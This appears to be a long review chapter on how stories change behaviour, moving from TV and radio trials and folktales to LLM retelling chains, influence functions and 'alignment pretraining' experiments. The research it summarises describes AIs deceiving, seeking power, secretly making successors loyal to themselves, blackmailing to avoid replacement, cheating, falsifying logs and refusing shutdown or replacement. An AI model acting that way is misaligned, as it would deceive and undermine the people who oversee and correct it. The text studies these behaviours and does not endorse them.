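A trial of the drama *MTV Shuga* measured behavior with more direct consequences. The season had eight 22-minute episodes, filmed in Nigeria in 2013, with stories about stigma and messages promoting HIV testing and discouraging risky sex (J-PAL, *MTV Shuga*). Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera (2019), in *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change*, randomly assigned young people in Nigerian cities to watch either *Shuga* or an unrelated series. Eight months later, the *Shuga* viewers were about twice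 as likely to have been tested for HIV. Sexually transmitted infections also became less common among the women who had watched it. Infections are harder to misreport than opinions, so this result is better evidence of changed behavior than questionnaire answers would be.

Banerjee and colleagues also varied what viewers learned about other people's attitudes and whom they watched with. Neither made a significant difference, so the series seems to have influenced viewers mainly as individuals. This is compatible with Paluck's account, because norms may matter more for conduct that others can see. A person can get an HIV test without anyone's approval, but someone who objects to a neighbor's proposal in public needs some idea of how the village will react.

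### Folktales and the societies that tell them

None of these studies can measure the effect of hearing the same kind of tale for centuries. The economists Stelios Michalopoulos and Melanie Meng Xue, in *Folklore* (2021), looked for traces of such an effect in a catalog of oral traditions from about 1,000 societies. Societies where the tricksters in traditional tales are more often punished for cheating others are more trusting and more prosperous today. Where competitions and challenges in the tales more often end in harm than in benefit, people are more averse to risk and less entrepreneurial. Societies whose tales show men as dominant and women as submissive also tend to give women a subordinate position.

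This correlation doesn't prove that tales shape character, because it could appear even if they had no influence. Suppose that 50 of 100 societies have reliable courts. Of those 50, 80% are trusting and 80% tell tales of punished tricksters. Of the 50 without reliable courts, 20% are trusting and 20% tell such tales. Within each group, societies that tell the tales are no more likely to be trusting than those that don't. Across all 100 societies, however, 34 of the 50 that tell the tales (68%) are trusting, compared with 16 of the 50 that don't (32%), and the whole difference comes from the courts.

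Customs can also shape stories, because people who already punish cheats may enjoy stories in which cheats suffer. Michalopoulos and Xue treat punished tricksters as a measure of a community's low tolerance for antisocial behavior, which the tales need not have caused. Neighboring societies also borrow both tales and customs, so 1,000 societies provide fewer than 1,000 independent cases.

The patterns also hold among the children of immigrants, who grew up in one country with ancestors from many, so present-day courts or wages are less likely to explain everything. But parents hand down habits, warnings and expectations along with their stories, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of the stories. The finding on tricksters also seems to conflict with the experiments on children, in which tales of punished liars had little effect. Tales of punishment may work slowly, or reassure listeners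 that other people will behave. Or they may mostly record what a society already thinks.

### Absorption and identification

Psychologists have proposed two main mechanisms by which a story might change its audience. Absorption, which they also call transportation, is a state in which a person's attention, imagination and feelings are all on the events of the story. An absorbed viewer has little attention to spare for objections. Identification means taking a character's point of view, so that the viewer wants what the character wants and feels the character's setbacks. A viewer can be absorbed in a film about a murderer without identifying with the murderer. Resemblance may make identification easier, but it isn't the same thing, as anyone who has worried about the rabbits in *Watership Down* knows. (Whether language models take after characters that resemble them is a separate question,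 since a model need not identify with anyone to do so.)

Absorption in a gripping story could make people more receptive to anything in it, including a villain's opinions, whereas identification should move them toward the conduct of one particular character. Brazilian women close in age to the heroines responded more strongly, which fits identification better, although they might also have treated the heroines' behavior as information about what women like them do.

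In the *Shuga* trial, the effects were stronger among viewers who said they were more involved in the story. We would expect this if absorption strengthens a story's effects, but Banerjee and colleagues could not assign involvement at random. Viewers who were already worried about HIV may have found the series more gripping and also been readier to get tested. Absorption may be necessary for a story to have an effect, but the story's content determines what the effect is. In the Rwandan experiment, listeners to the two serials were about equally interested, attentive and talkative, yet their ideas about marriage and dissent differed.

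Paluck cites research in which fiction influenced people less when it overlapped heavily with their own lives, because they read it more critically. Rwandans had good reason to dispute a radio character's theory of how violence starts, but less reason to dispute that a girl might defy her family for love. A familiar setting might therefore make an audience more skeptical of a story's factual claims while making its characters' conduct easier to copy. No experiment described here tested these two effects separately.

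### What influential stories have that memorable ones may lack

Counterintuitive content, such as a talking animal, often helps people remember and retell a story, but it may not make them act on it. In the experiments on conduct, stories with talking animals worked no better than stories with human characters, and sometimes worse. The serials that changed behavior were realistic. Globo set its *novelas* in recognizable places and had characters celebrate national holidays at the same time as the viewers, and *Musekeweya* followed the routines of rural Rwandan life.

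Bad news also helps stories survive retelling, but it has shown less value for changing behavior. Good conduct may help with both, since morally good vignettes survived retelling somewhat better in Stubbersfield's experiments and the George Washington story increased confessions. The stories that influenced behavior also tended to show something the audience could do soon afterwards, such as own up, object to a proposal or get a test. A story can be memorable without this feature, as with "Snow White", which has lasted for two centuries but shows most listeners little that they could do themselves.

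Some of the influence came from how people encountered the story, not from its content. Rwandans listened to *Musekeweya* with their neighbors for a year, and Brazilians saw small families on television every evening. A plot summary would leave out both the repetition and the company. Memory hardly mattered in the tests on children, who had to act within minutes. It should matter more when the occasion to act comes years later. To still influence people who have forgotten it by then, a story would need to have changed a habit or an expectation in the meantime.

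"Pinocchio" would be a good story for testing these differences. The nose that grows with every lie is strange, easy to picture and central to the plot, so it should be easy to remember. Researchers could write one version in which Pinocchio confesses and his father is delighted, and another in which he only gets caught, keeping the nose in both. They could then ask children whether they had peeked at something they were told not to look at, both on the day they heard the story and a month later, and have them retell the story each time.

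## What existing language models show without retraining

Researchers can run a transmission chain with a language model much as they do with people. They give the model a story, ask for a shorter version, and use that version as the input for the next step. The model has the whole text available at each step, so it can omit details but can't forget them the way a person can. These chains therefore resemble human decisions about what to pass on more than human memory.

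The model's parameters don't change during a chain, so the model learns nothing lasting from the story, and the chain can only reveal habits it already had. To find out where those habits come from, researchers count phrases in the training text or estimate which training documents made a particular answer more likely.

### ChatGPT retells stories from human experiments

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT the material from five experiments with people, including Bebbington's story about an eventful flight and the creation stories from Berl's experiment. They preregistered their predictions, then asked the version of ChatGPT available in January 2023 to summarize each text, make it shorter and leave out information if necessary. They fed each summary back with the same instruction, running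 five chains of three steps for each experiment.

| Content ChatGPT kept more of | Compared with | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 0.058 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 0.117 |
| Social information | Nonsocial information | 0.321 |
| Threats in a product report | Other negative or neutral statements | 0.523 |
| Negative statements in the same report | Neutral statements | 0.070 |
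| Negative, social and biologically counterintuitive content in creation stories | Other content | 0.076 |

Each coefficient is a difference between two shares. The value 0.117 means that the share of negative events ChatGPT kept was about 12 percentage points higher than the share of positive events it kept. ChatGPT also tended to interpret ambiguous details negatively (0.183), as people had. In one such detail, a man took an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her.

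ChatGPT retained gossip better than ordinary social interactions, which explains most of its preference for social information. Mesoudi's participants had retold the two about equally well. ChatGPT also favored stereotypical details from the first step, whereas people early in the chain had favored details that contradicted stereotypes. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that human biases can differ between attention, memory and transmission, while a model's biases can only come from its training material. If that material is full of stereotypes, threats and gossip because people like to repeat them, the model will reproduce the preference without any evolved psychology.

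That may be right, but the experiments did not examine the training material, and some of the results have a simpler explanation. ChatGPT may simply have been good at judging what mattered in each text. In the social story, a student has an affair with a professor, and the nonsocial details include the weather. A person shortening this story would cut the weather before the affair. The product report was meant to help a friend decide whether to buy a pair of running shoes, and a warning about sprained ankles is more useful for that than a remark about the fabric's smell.

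The evidence also comes from very few texts. Five chains that start from the same story differ only because the model's output is partly random, so they are weak evidence of how it would treat other stories. Most of the change happened in the first step, and the summaries were fairly stable after that. Acerbi and Stubbersfield conclude that a single summary is enough to produce the biases.

### A hundred retellings by a newer model

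In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran much longer chains, of 100 steps each, with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, they told the model that the text came from an AI agent and asked it to share the important parts with the next agent. They ran 100 chains for most texts.

One text was a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. Of its 26 marked details, an average of 8.8, or 34%, survived to the end. Nearly all of the loss had happened by step 20, leaving a stable text of about 50 words. If every detail had been equally likely to disappear at every step, about 81% would have been left at that point. This early loss resembles the human chains, in which the first reteller cut the most.

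The city's name survived in every chain, and the name of its council survived in half of them. People's names, dates and the vote count survived between a quarter and a half of the time. Quotations and hedges (such as a politician's warning that the budget was "likely to increase") mostly disappeared within one to three steps. A value-laden story that depends on a character's exact words or doubts might therefore lose them quickly, although a news article is weak evidence about stories.

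Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote five versions of a post about moving to a new job, with the same facts but different levels of emotional intensity. Another language model rated the intensity on a seven-point scale. The most intense version's rating fell from 6.75 to 3.65 and the second most intense version's from 5.05 to 1.50, while the middle version's fell by less than a point. The second most intense version ended up less intense than one that had started out mild.

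In a related test, the posts expressed different emotions. The judging model still classified the anxious posts as anxious in 96% of chains, the angry ones as angry in 94% and the joyful ones as joyful in 89%. It still classified the hopeful posts as hopeful in only 32% of chains, and the disgusted ones as disgusted in 4%. Even the emotions that lasted may still have weakened, because the judge had to choose which of five emotions fitted best. A post with only a trace of anger would count as angry if no other emotion was stronger. Disgust also faded quickly in Breithaupt's human chains, but the model usually turned it into hope.

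A balanced essay on data privacy presented three points of view. The final versions kept fewer than one on average (0.91), and only 59% still acknowledged that the choice involved trade-offs. This loosely resembles the way moral choices vanished from human retellings, though no character in the essay had to decide anything.

People who read the original version of an intensely emotional post gave it 3.98 out of 7 for how likely it was to stay with them, while those who read the version that had gone through the chain gave it 2.74. Readers also found the retold post less genuine.

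### Why the results differ

ChatGPT preserved bad news and threats, whereas Gemini toned down strong feeling and made negative posts more neutral. These results seem to conflict partly because the studies measured different things, as happened with disgust in the human experiments. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted details, while Ghafouri and Ferrara had a judge rate the tone.

The instructions also differed. ChatGPT had to shorten a story, while Gemini had to pass on the important parts to another AI. Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment shows that the wording can matter a lot. After the hundredth step, they asked the model to share the text with a human reader instead. In that step, the share of anxious posts still classified as anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and the share of angry posts still classified as angry fell from 94% to 59%. Most of the posts that changed became hopeful. The model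 was the same, so the new instruction must have caused most of this change.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues studied how the task affects longer chains. They used six models, 20 starting texts and chains of 50 steps, and asked the models to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They measured whether texts that started out different became more alike. They call a value an attractor if a property of the text moves toward it wherever that property starts.

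They estimated attractors by fitting a line to the results, final value = *I* + *s* × initial value. If *s* lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to an attractor at *I* / (1 − *s*), with strength 1 − |*s*|. Suppose positivity runs from −1 to 1 and a model's line has *I* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.5. The attractor is then at 0.4 and has strength 0.5. A gloomy text at −0.8 reaches −0.2 after one chain, 0.1 after a second and 0.25 after a third, while a text at 0.4 stays there. This resembles the drift toward prior beliefs in Griffiths and Kalish's proof, but the method does not assume that a model has such beliefs.

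Freer tasks had stronger attractors. Texts converged most when a model was asked to continue them, less when it was asked to write something inspired by them, and least when it was asked to rephrase them. Rephrasing largely preserved the texts' original range of positivity. Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, had a stronger attractor than the other properties and quickly fell to almost nothing. Differences between models after the first step did not always last. Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic.

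A different model might therefore have given Acerbi and Stubbersfield different results. They expected the biases they found to persist in later models because the training would be similar, but Gemini 3.0 Flash is three years newer and comes from another company. Post-training may explain some of the difference. When Perez and colleagues compared two base models with their post-trained versions, post-training strengthened the pull away from toxic language. It did not clearly shift the attractor for positivity, so post-training may not always make retellings more cheerful. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that training for helpfulness turned anxiety into hope in their last step, but they did not test a base model.

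To find out which explanation matters most, researchers would have to change one thing at a time. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a telephone game that varies only the instruction, using one model and the same 20 starting texts. One of the three instructions tells the model only to relay the message and doesn't mention accuracy. Such controls are necessary because the test itself can affect the results. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) reports a sharp, fully reproducible change in the output of models fed their own text that came from the test procedure, not the models. Nobody has yet given the stories from the human experiments to old and new models, with and without post-training, under both sets of instructions. Until someone does, it is safest to treat a model's content biases as specific to that model and task.

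### Where "as an AI language model" comes from

Chatbots often begin answers about themselves with "as an AI language model," a phrase they could have picked up from the web or from their developers' examples. *Who Put the I in AI?* compares these sources by counting phrases in the training text of two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which predates the spread of chatbot transcripts. Dolma approximates OLMo 2's pretraining text. The other two collections come from OLMo 2's post-training and contain example dialogues and pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

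| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

Dolma has about 2.6 trillion tokens, so the first phrase occurs roughly 730 times in it. The example dialogues are 4,000 times smaller, at about 0.65 billion tokens, but contain the phrase around 1,700 times. The copies in the dialogues all come late in training.

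The models' output changed at the same point. OLMo 2 referred to itself as an AI in 1.8% of its continuations at the end of pretraining, and in 31.1% after training on the example dialogues. The base model could already write about AIs, but it did not speak as one by default. Over the course of pretraining, 29% of its continuations mentioned an AI in the third person. Of the continuations it wrote in the first person as an AI, 74% came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot.

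This contradicted the study's prediction that OLMo 2 would learn the phrase from the chatbot text in its pretraining data. One test gave the model the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and measured how likely it was to continue with "access" or "feelings." At the end of pretraining, the probability was 0.96 for "access" and 0.001 for "feelings." People write "I don't have access" much more often than "I don't have feelings." After the example dialogues, the two words were about equally likely, at roughly 0.24 and 0.25.

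Later post-training on answer pairs reduced how often the model claimed to be conscious when asked plainly, from 25.2% to 12.4%. But when prompted to ignore its guidelines, the finished model claimed consciousness in 19 of 25 answers. Removing the special markers that show whose turn it is in a chat reduced the share of continuations in which the finished model referred to itself as an AI from 33.8% to 5.2%. The trained self-description therefore depended on the context in which an Assistant normally speaks.

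These results suggest that the standard wording of AI self-descriptions comes mostly from post-training, at least in models like these. The post-training text contains the phrase "I don't have feelings" roughly 220 times, so an Assistant's statement that it has no feelings is poor evidence about which stories influenced it. The same would be true of a statement that it has feelings, if developers had trained it to say so.

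However, the Assistant's character need not come from the same texts as its wording. A search for exact phrases misses a robot in a novel who tells the captain, "I was built to look after this crew." Post-training could also teach a model to call itself an AI, which would connect the Assistant to everything the model learned in pretraining about AIs, whether obedient, murderous or bored. Much of the Assistant's character would then come from millions of older texts, even though the model learned the label from a few thousand example dialogues. This would fit the hypothesis of Marks and colleagues. The counts are compatible with this possibility but don't test it.

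Phrases such as "the chatbot said" occur 1,415 times in Dolma and only once in the two post-training collections combined. The study rightly does not treat this as evidence that post-training removed the outside view of machines, because the collections are so small that we would expect less than one occurrence at Dolma's rate.

All the models had between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot. The Pile was also assembled before chatbots were popular. Newer pretraining collections may include far more chatbot transcripts and trillions of model-generated tokens, so "as an AI language model" could be much more common in them. A larger model might also need fewer examples to adopt a phrase.

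### Tracing an answer back to training documents

Suppose an Assistant asks its user not to shut it down. *Influence functions*, an introduction to the subject, asks how we could tell whether the model had learned as a general rule that staying on is useful for almost any goal, or was repeating what AIs say in its training text. The direct test would be to remove one document, retrain the model from scratch and see whether the request became less likely. Doing this for each of a billion documents would take far too much compute.

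An influence function estimates the result from a single trained model. For a document *d* and an answer *a*, the basic formula is

influence = *g*<sub>*a*</sub><sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> *g*<sub>*d*</sub>

Here *g*<sub>*d*</sub> is the gradient for the document, a list with one number per parameter giving how fast the penalty on the document rises as that parameter increases. *g*<sub>*a*</sub> is the gradient for the answer, and the superscript T means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. If the lists point in similar directions, a change that makes the document more predictable also makes the answer more predictable, and the score is positive. The matrix *H*, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the average penalty on all the training text curves as the parameters change. Its inverse, *H*<sup>−1</sup>, gives less weight to changes that would sharply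 raise that average penalty.

A model with two parameters shows why *H* matters. Suppose the answer's gradient is (1, 2) and two stories have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 3). Without *H*, the first story scores 3 and the second scores 6. If the average penalty curves four times as sharply for the second parameter as for the first, *H*<sup>−1</sup> divides the second parameter's contribution by four. The second story's score then falls to 1.5, and the first story becomes more influential.

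In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four language models with about 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Nobody had used it on language models that large. Many of the answers they traced came from conversations with an AI assistant, including one about shutdown. Analyzing the assistant's model would have taken too much computation, so they estimated which documents would have influenced the same answers in smaller models. The patterns of influence changed considerably with model size, and they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the assistant's model.

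Anthropic also reports in its study that a document's influence fell to nearly zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the model's answer. If an answer describes an honest ship's computer and then names it, a document that names the computer before describing it might have almost no influence. This makes it harder to imagine that a model extracts a story's lesson and applies it freely, though the larger models did generalize more abstractly.

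The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the parameters would reduce the average penalty, but developers usually stop training language models earlier. Nobody can compute *H*<sup>−1</sup> exactly for billions of parameters, so researchers use approximations. Scores for single documents can also miss the effect of a group. If a training collection has a thousand retellings of one story, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, even if together they shaped the answer. Each copy of the most repeated stories could therefore get a low score.

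In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores find the right documents. They trained a second model without the sentences they could identify as showing a particular grammatical pattern or supporting a particular fact. They selected test cases that the full model got right and the second model got wrong. The removed sentences probably mattered for these cases, so a good method should rank those sentences highly.

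The results depended on what the model had learned. With the best approximation, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the right pattern for phrases like "There are few cars." For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself," the share was only 30%, although an ordinary keyword search found suitable sentences every time. For facts, it was at most 35%. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant in some way. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to match "himself" to "boy."

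Facts were harder to isolate. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only three to four percentage points, so the models could often reach the right answer from other clues. When the researchers traced facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things in the fact, for example Paris without France. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." A trait such as honesty is probably spread over even more documents than a fact about a capital city, and we have no list of sentences to check the ranking against.

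Ordinary influence scores pick out documents on the general subject of an answer and can miss the trait a researcher cares about, according to work by Kowal and colleagues (2026) cited by Sindlinger and colleagues. If an Assistant politely refuses to delete its own backup, for instance, the score might lead to documents about backups when the researcher wants to know where the refusal came from. Kowal and colleagues found that measuring influence on the model's internal representation of the trait worked better. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, work backward from a model's answer. They adjust the model to make that answer more or less likely, then look for the training texts whose penalties change most. Their method can trace style as well as facts.

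Attribution methods can disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever one supports a preferred claim. The best check is to remove the highly ranked documents and retrain the model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) did this for 15 grammatical patterns, and removing the most influential sentences hurt accuracy more than removing the same number at random. The retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours, for models trained on at most about 100 million words.

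### Keeping a detail and applying it to oneself

When developers use a model to write synthetic training documents, what it keeps or leaves out when retelling stories helps determine the next model's training data. If it removes doubt and disgust from a story, the next model would be trained on a calmer version, perhaps thousands of times.

But a retelling reveals very little about the identity of the model that wrote it. If a ship's computer in a story hides a mistake and locks out the crew to avoid being replaced, any good summary will include the lockout, because the plot depends on it. An Assistant should include it whether it would report its own mistakes or conceal them. A model might also leave the story's moral out of every summary and still have learned from it in pretraining, which penalizes prediction errors on every token.

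Phrase counts and influence scores are closer to the training process, but they don't measure a model's conduct either. A count measures how often a model had the chance to learn some words. An influence score usually concerns the probability of a particular text, such as "I would never deceive you," and a model can produce that sentence whether or not it goes on to deceive anyone. Researchers have to train otherwise identical models with and without a story, then compare their conduct, to find out whether the story changes what a model does.

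## Training models on descriptions of AI

If the Assistant draws on the AI characters in its training text, as Marks and colleagues expect, people who write warnings about dangerous AI may be helping to create it. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calls this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025). Misalignment here means conduct that a model's developers consider wrong, such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

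### The hypothesis and the main objection

A model that learns to predict blog posts about scheming AIs also learns that powerful AIs in blog posts tend to scheme. If a later prompt introduces the next speaker as a powerful AI, the model is more likely to continue with scheming. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner points out that much of the misbehavior researchers have since observed closely matches what people had predicted online. But good predictions would also match the misbehavior without having caused it. Turner thinks the hypothesis is probably right about the mechanism but still calls it "pretty hypothetical."

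The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI called Agent-4 ends up with goals its makers never intended. Critics told the group that such stories could bring about what they describe. The group replies in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that post-training matters much more than pretraining. Claude, for example, mostly behaves like the helpful assistant that Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. It also seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which most internet text doesn't reflect.

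The group also discusses an experiment at Anthropic by Hu and colleagues, who trained Claude on fake documents reporting that Claude constantly cheats on its tasks. Claude cheated more afterwards, but the tendency dropped sharply after every kind of post-training that addressed its conduct. The group thinks any one story would make little difference, because models learn from thousands of stories about good and bad AIs and millions about good and bad people.

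A commenter on the piece replied that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining in situations that post-training didn't cover. Pretraining would then matter most where developers have the least control, so Claude's good behavior in ordinary conversations can't settle the question.

### Four models that learned different things about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis by changing what models learned about AI from the start. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained on 50 billion tokens.

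- The baseline model got ordinary text.
- For the filtered model, a program removed documents about AI and filled the gaps with copies of other documents.
- The bad-AI model got ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs deceive people, seek power or misbehave in other ways.
- The good-AI model got ordinary text plus the same amount of synthetic text about AIs that face similar temptations and behave well.

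The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions each. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either give the successor the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which a model picks the action its developers consider wrong.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. For each of these questions, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents with good AIs and about as many with bad ones, in forms such as news articles, lectures and science fiction passages. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect extends beyond the scenarios in the training text.

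| Model | Misalignment rate, matched questions | Misalignment rate, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Bad-AI | 51% | 40% |
| Good-AI | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues averaged the results over both orders of the two answers, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50%. The baseline's 45% is close to that, and it favored one answer position more than the other models did. Its score may therefore partly reflect a poor grasp of the questions rather than a preference for bad conduct. A poor grasp of the questions can't explain the good-AI model's 9%, and can't easily explain the filtered model's 31%, since ignorance about AI should push a model toward 50%.

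It is harder to say which text made the baseline worse than the filtered model. The filter discarded about 9% of the pretraining documents, including any that mentioned HAL 9000, large language models or OpenAI, and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous." One document it removed was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course. Stories about murderous machines may have caused the difference, but so may technical papers or news about the industry.

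### Why good examples had more effect than bad ones

On the matched questions, training on documents about good AIs lowered the misalignment rate by 36 points, while training on documents about bad AIs raised it by only 6. One likely reason is that the web already has many descriptions of bad AIs and few of good ones. A model that already predicts an AI's betrayal fairly well would learn less from another example of betrayal than from an example of an AI turning down a chance to escape.

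Tice and colleagues also point out that the AI in their good documents often considers the bad action and then rejects it, so the model learns about the temptation and the response together. The model trained on filtered data rarely read about AIs in dangerous situations at all. This difference may be why adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Doing both lowered the rate only a little further, to about 4%.

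The imbalance also depended on timing. The team trained other models that got the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. These models saw less than a tenth as much synthetic text. The table below shows their misalignment rates on the matched questions, before and after post-training.

| Synthetic documents | When the model got them | Before post-training | After post-training |
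|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45% | 41% |
| Bad AIs | Throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad AIs | Midtraining only | 67% | 47% |
| Bad AIs | After midtraining | 74% | 48% |
| Good AIs | Throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Good AIs | Midtraining only | 6% | 20% |
| Good AIs | After midtraining | 1% | 14% |

Bad documents could increase misalignment when they came late in training, including on the held-out questions, where the rate rose from 40% to as much as 68%. So web text full of bad AIs can't fully explain why bad documents had little effect in the original comparison. The model that got bad documents throughout became less misaligned early in midtraining, although the share of bad documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for this.

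### What post-training left

All the models went through the same post-training, on about two million example conversations and then about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The good-AI model remained much less misaligned than the baseline afterwards. When the prompt described the Assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, the good-AI model's misalignment rate was 9%, compared with 34% for the baseline. This is evidence against the AI Futures Project's view that pretraining hardly matters once post-training is over.

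But this post-training was much lighter than a leading company's. It included no reward-based training on math or coding problems, and its safety examples mostly covered dangerous or toxic user requests rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch explains why the good-AI models got slightly worse. The results therefore fit the commenter's idea that pretraining matters where post-training has gaps.

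The model that got bad documents throughout ended up better than the baseline (27% against 41%). The team suggests that a model with more experience of bad conduct may be easier to train out of it. This is puzzling because the safety examples had little to do with that conduct. The models that got bad documents late did not benefit.

Two further experiments tested how durable the effects were. After another 728 million tokens of training on Python programs and multiple-choice questions, the models' misalignment rates stayed roughly the same. But training on examples of bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four main models broadly misaligned, and the good-AI model's earlier training on examples of good conduct did not consistently protect it. After training on risky financial advice, for example, it recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

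Each condition had only one training run, and the test asked models to choose between two described actions. A model trained on thousands of similar scenarios could learn to recognize the right answer and still delete a file it was supposed to keep when carrying out a task.

### Short scenarios and long stories

Some of the project's synthetic text was more traditional fiction. One collection by Tice and colleagues had 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI. Huckleberry Finn, for example, got a happy and steadfast AI companion. These stories averaged nearly 170,000 tokens. Another collection had 28,872 stories about an invented kind of entity with admirable principles, with an average length of about 12,000 tokens.

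Both collections reduced misalignment much less than the scenario documents, which averaged about 740 tokens. Nearly everything in a short scenario concerns the AI's decision, whereas a novel also describes its setting and other characters. If this difference explains the result, features that make a story enjoyable for people could weaken its effect on a model.

But the scenario documents also resembled the test questions much more closely. These documents included science fiction passages and film plots, so fiction itself may not be the problem. To find out, researchers would have to write the same decision as a paragraph, a short story and a novel, then test all three with the same number of tokens.

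### The same documents in an OpenAI model

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether these effects would carry over to a stronger model and more realistic situations. They trained three versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One version was trained on 230,000 of the good-AI documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of bad-AI documents, and the third on neither.

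The researchers then trained all three versions to reason, using examples and rewards for solving math, coding and question-answering tasks. They left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

On the multiple-choice questions from the earlier study, the version with good documents did best and the one with bad documents did worst. The differences were smaller than in Tice's models, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three versions behaved much better overall.

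The pattern mostly disappeared in chat tests, which included situations from real ChatGPT use that tend to produce deception, and a scenario in which the model could blackmail a person who threatened to replace it. On most of these tests, the versions trained on good and bad documents scored about the same. The version trained on good documents did better on blackmail, but the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being in difficult cases. Both did at least as well as the version that got no documents.

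In the agent tests, models could break rules secretly or cheat on coding problems that had no honest solution. Average scores did not differ significantly between the three versions. Training on the good documents gave the best results in the test of falsifying logs and the worst in the test of checking long documents.

OpenAI suggests that the documents made the model more likely to notice or consider alignment failures. Reward-based training can only strengthen behavior that a model sometimes produces. Suppose that in 1 of 100 attempts a model checks whether a shortcut is dishonest, and that documents about cheating AIs raise this to 10 of 100. If training rewards the attempts that avoid the shortcut, it now has ten times as many useful attempts to reinforce. A story about a dishonest AI could increase this checking as effectively as a story about an honest one.

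This would explain why good and bad documents often had similar effects in chat, and perhaps why Tice's bad-AI model improved so much in post-training. But OpenAI's experiment rewarded correct answers, not honesty, so it isn't clear why greater awareness of cheating would have led to better conduct.

The comparison also lacked a version trained on 340 million tokens of unrelated documents, so some of the improvement over the version without documents could have come from extra training on ordinary prose. OpenAI also raises the possibility that the documents taught the models to recognize tests rather than to behave better in general. Training on documents that explain deception without showing any AI choose for or against it would help test whether salience is the cause. If it is, those documents should work about as well as the stories.

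There may also have been too little text, or later reward-based training may have had more influence. The results are closer than Tice's to what the AI Futures Project would expect. Geodesic Research, which ran Tice's study, has since written that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" when companies apply their full post-training.

### Telling a model what it is

The documents in these experiments were about AIs in general, and the model had to apply them to itself. Developers can also train a model directly on statements about itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, examined the effects of one such statement, which specifies what "I" refers to.

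The researchers wrote five answers to the question of what a model is: it could be its parameters, the running process, its whole family of versions, its goal or its preferences. For each answer, they trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues about identity. A model trained to identify with its parameters, for example, learned that any copy of them was itself, that changing them would produce a different individual, and that it would end when no copy existed. Another language model checked that the dialogues expressed no wishes, intentions or value judgments and made no claims about consciousness.

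Hao and Ho then proposed to each model that its maintainers permanently end one of the five things. They specified that this would not affect its work, so the model had no practical reason to object. In other scenarios, the model had to say whether an identical copy was itself, whether it would accept replacement, and whether it would approve an unnecessary copy of itself. The table gives averages over the five models.

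| What the model learned that it is | Change in refusals to end that thing | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Approves copying itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its parameters | +45 points | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| The running process | +52 points | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |
| Its model family | +27 points | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
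| Its goal | +8 points | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Its preferences | +24 points | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| No added training | | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |

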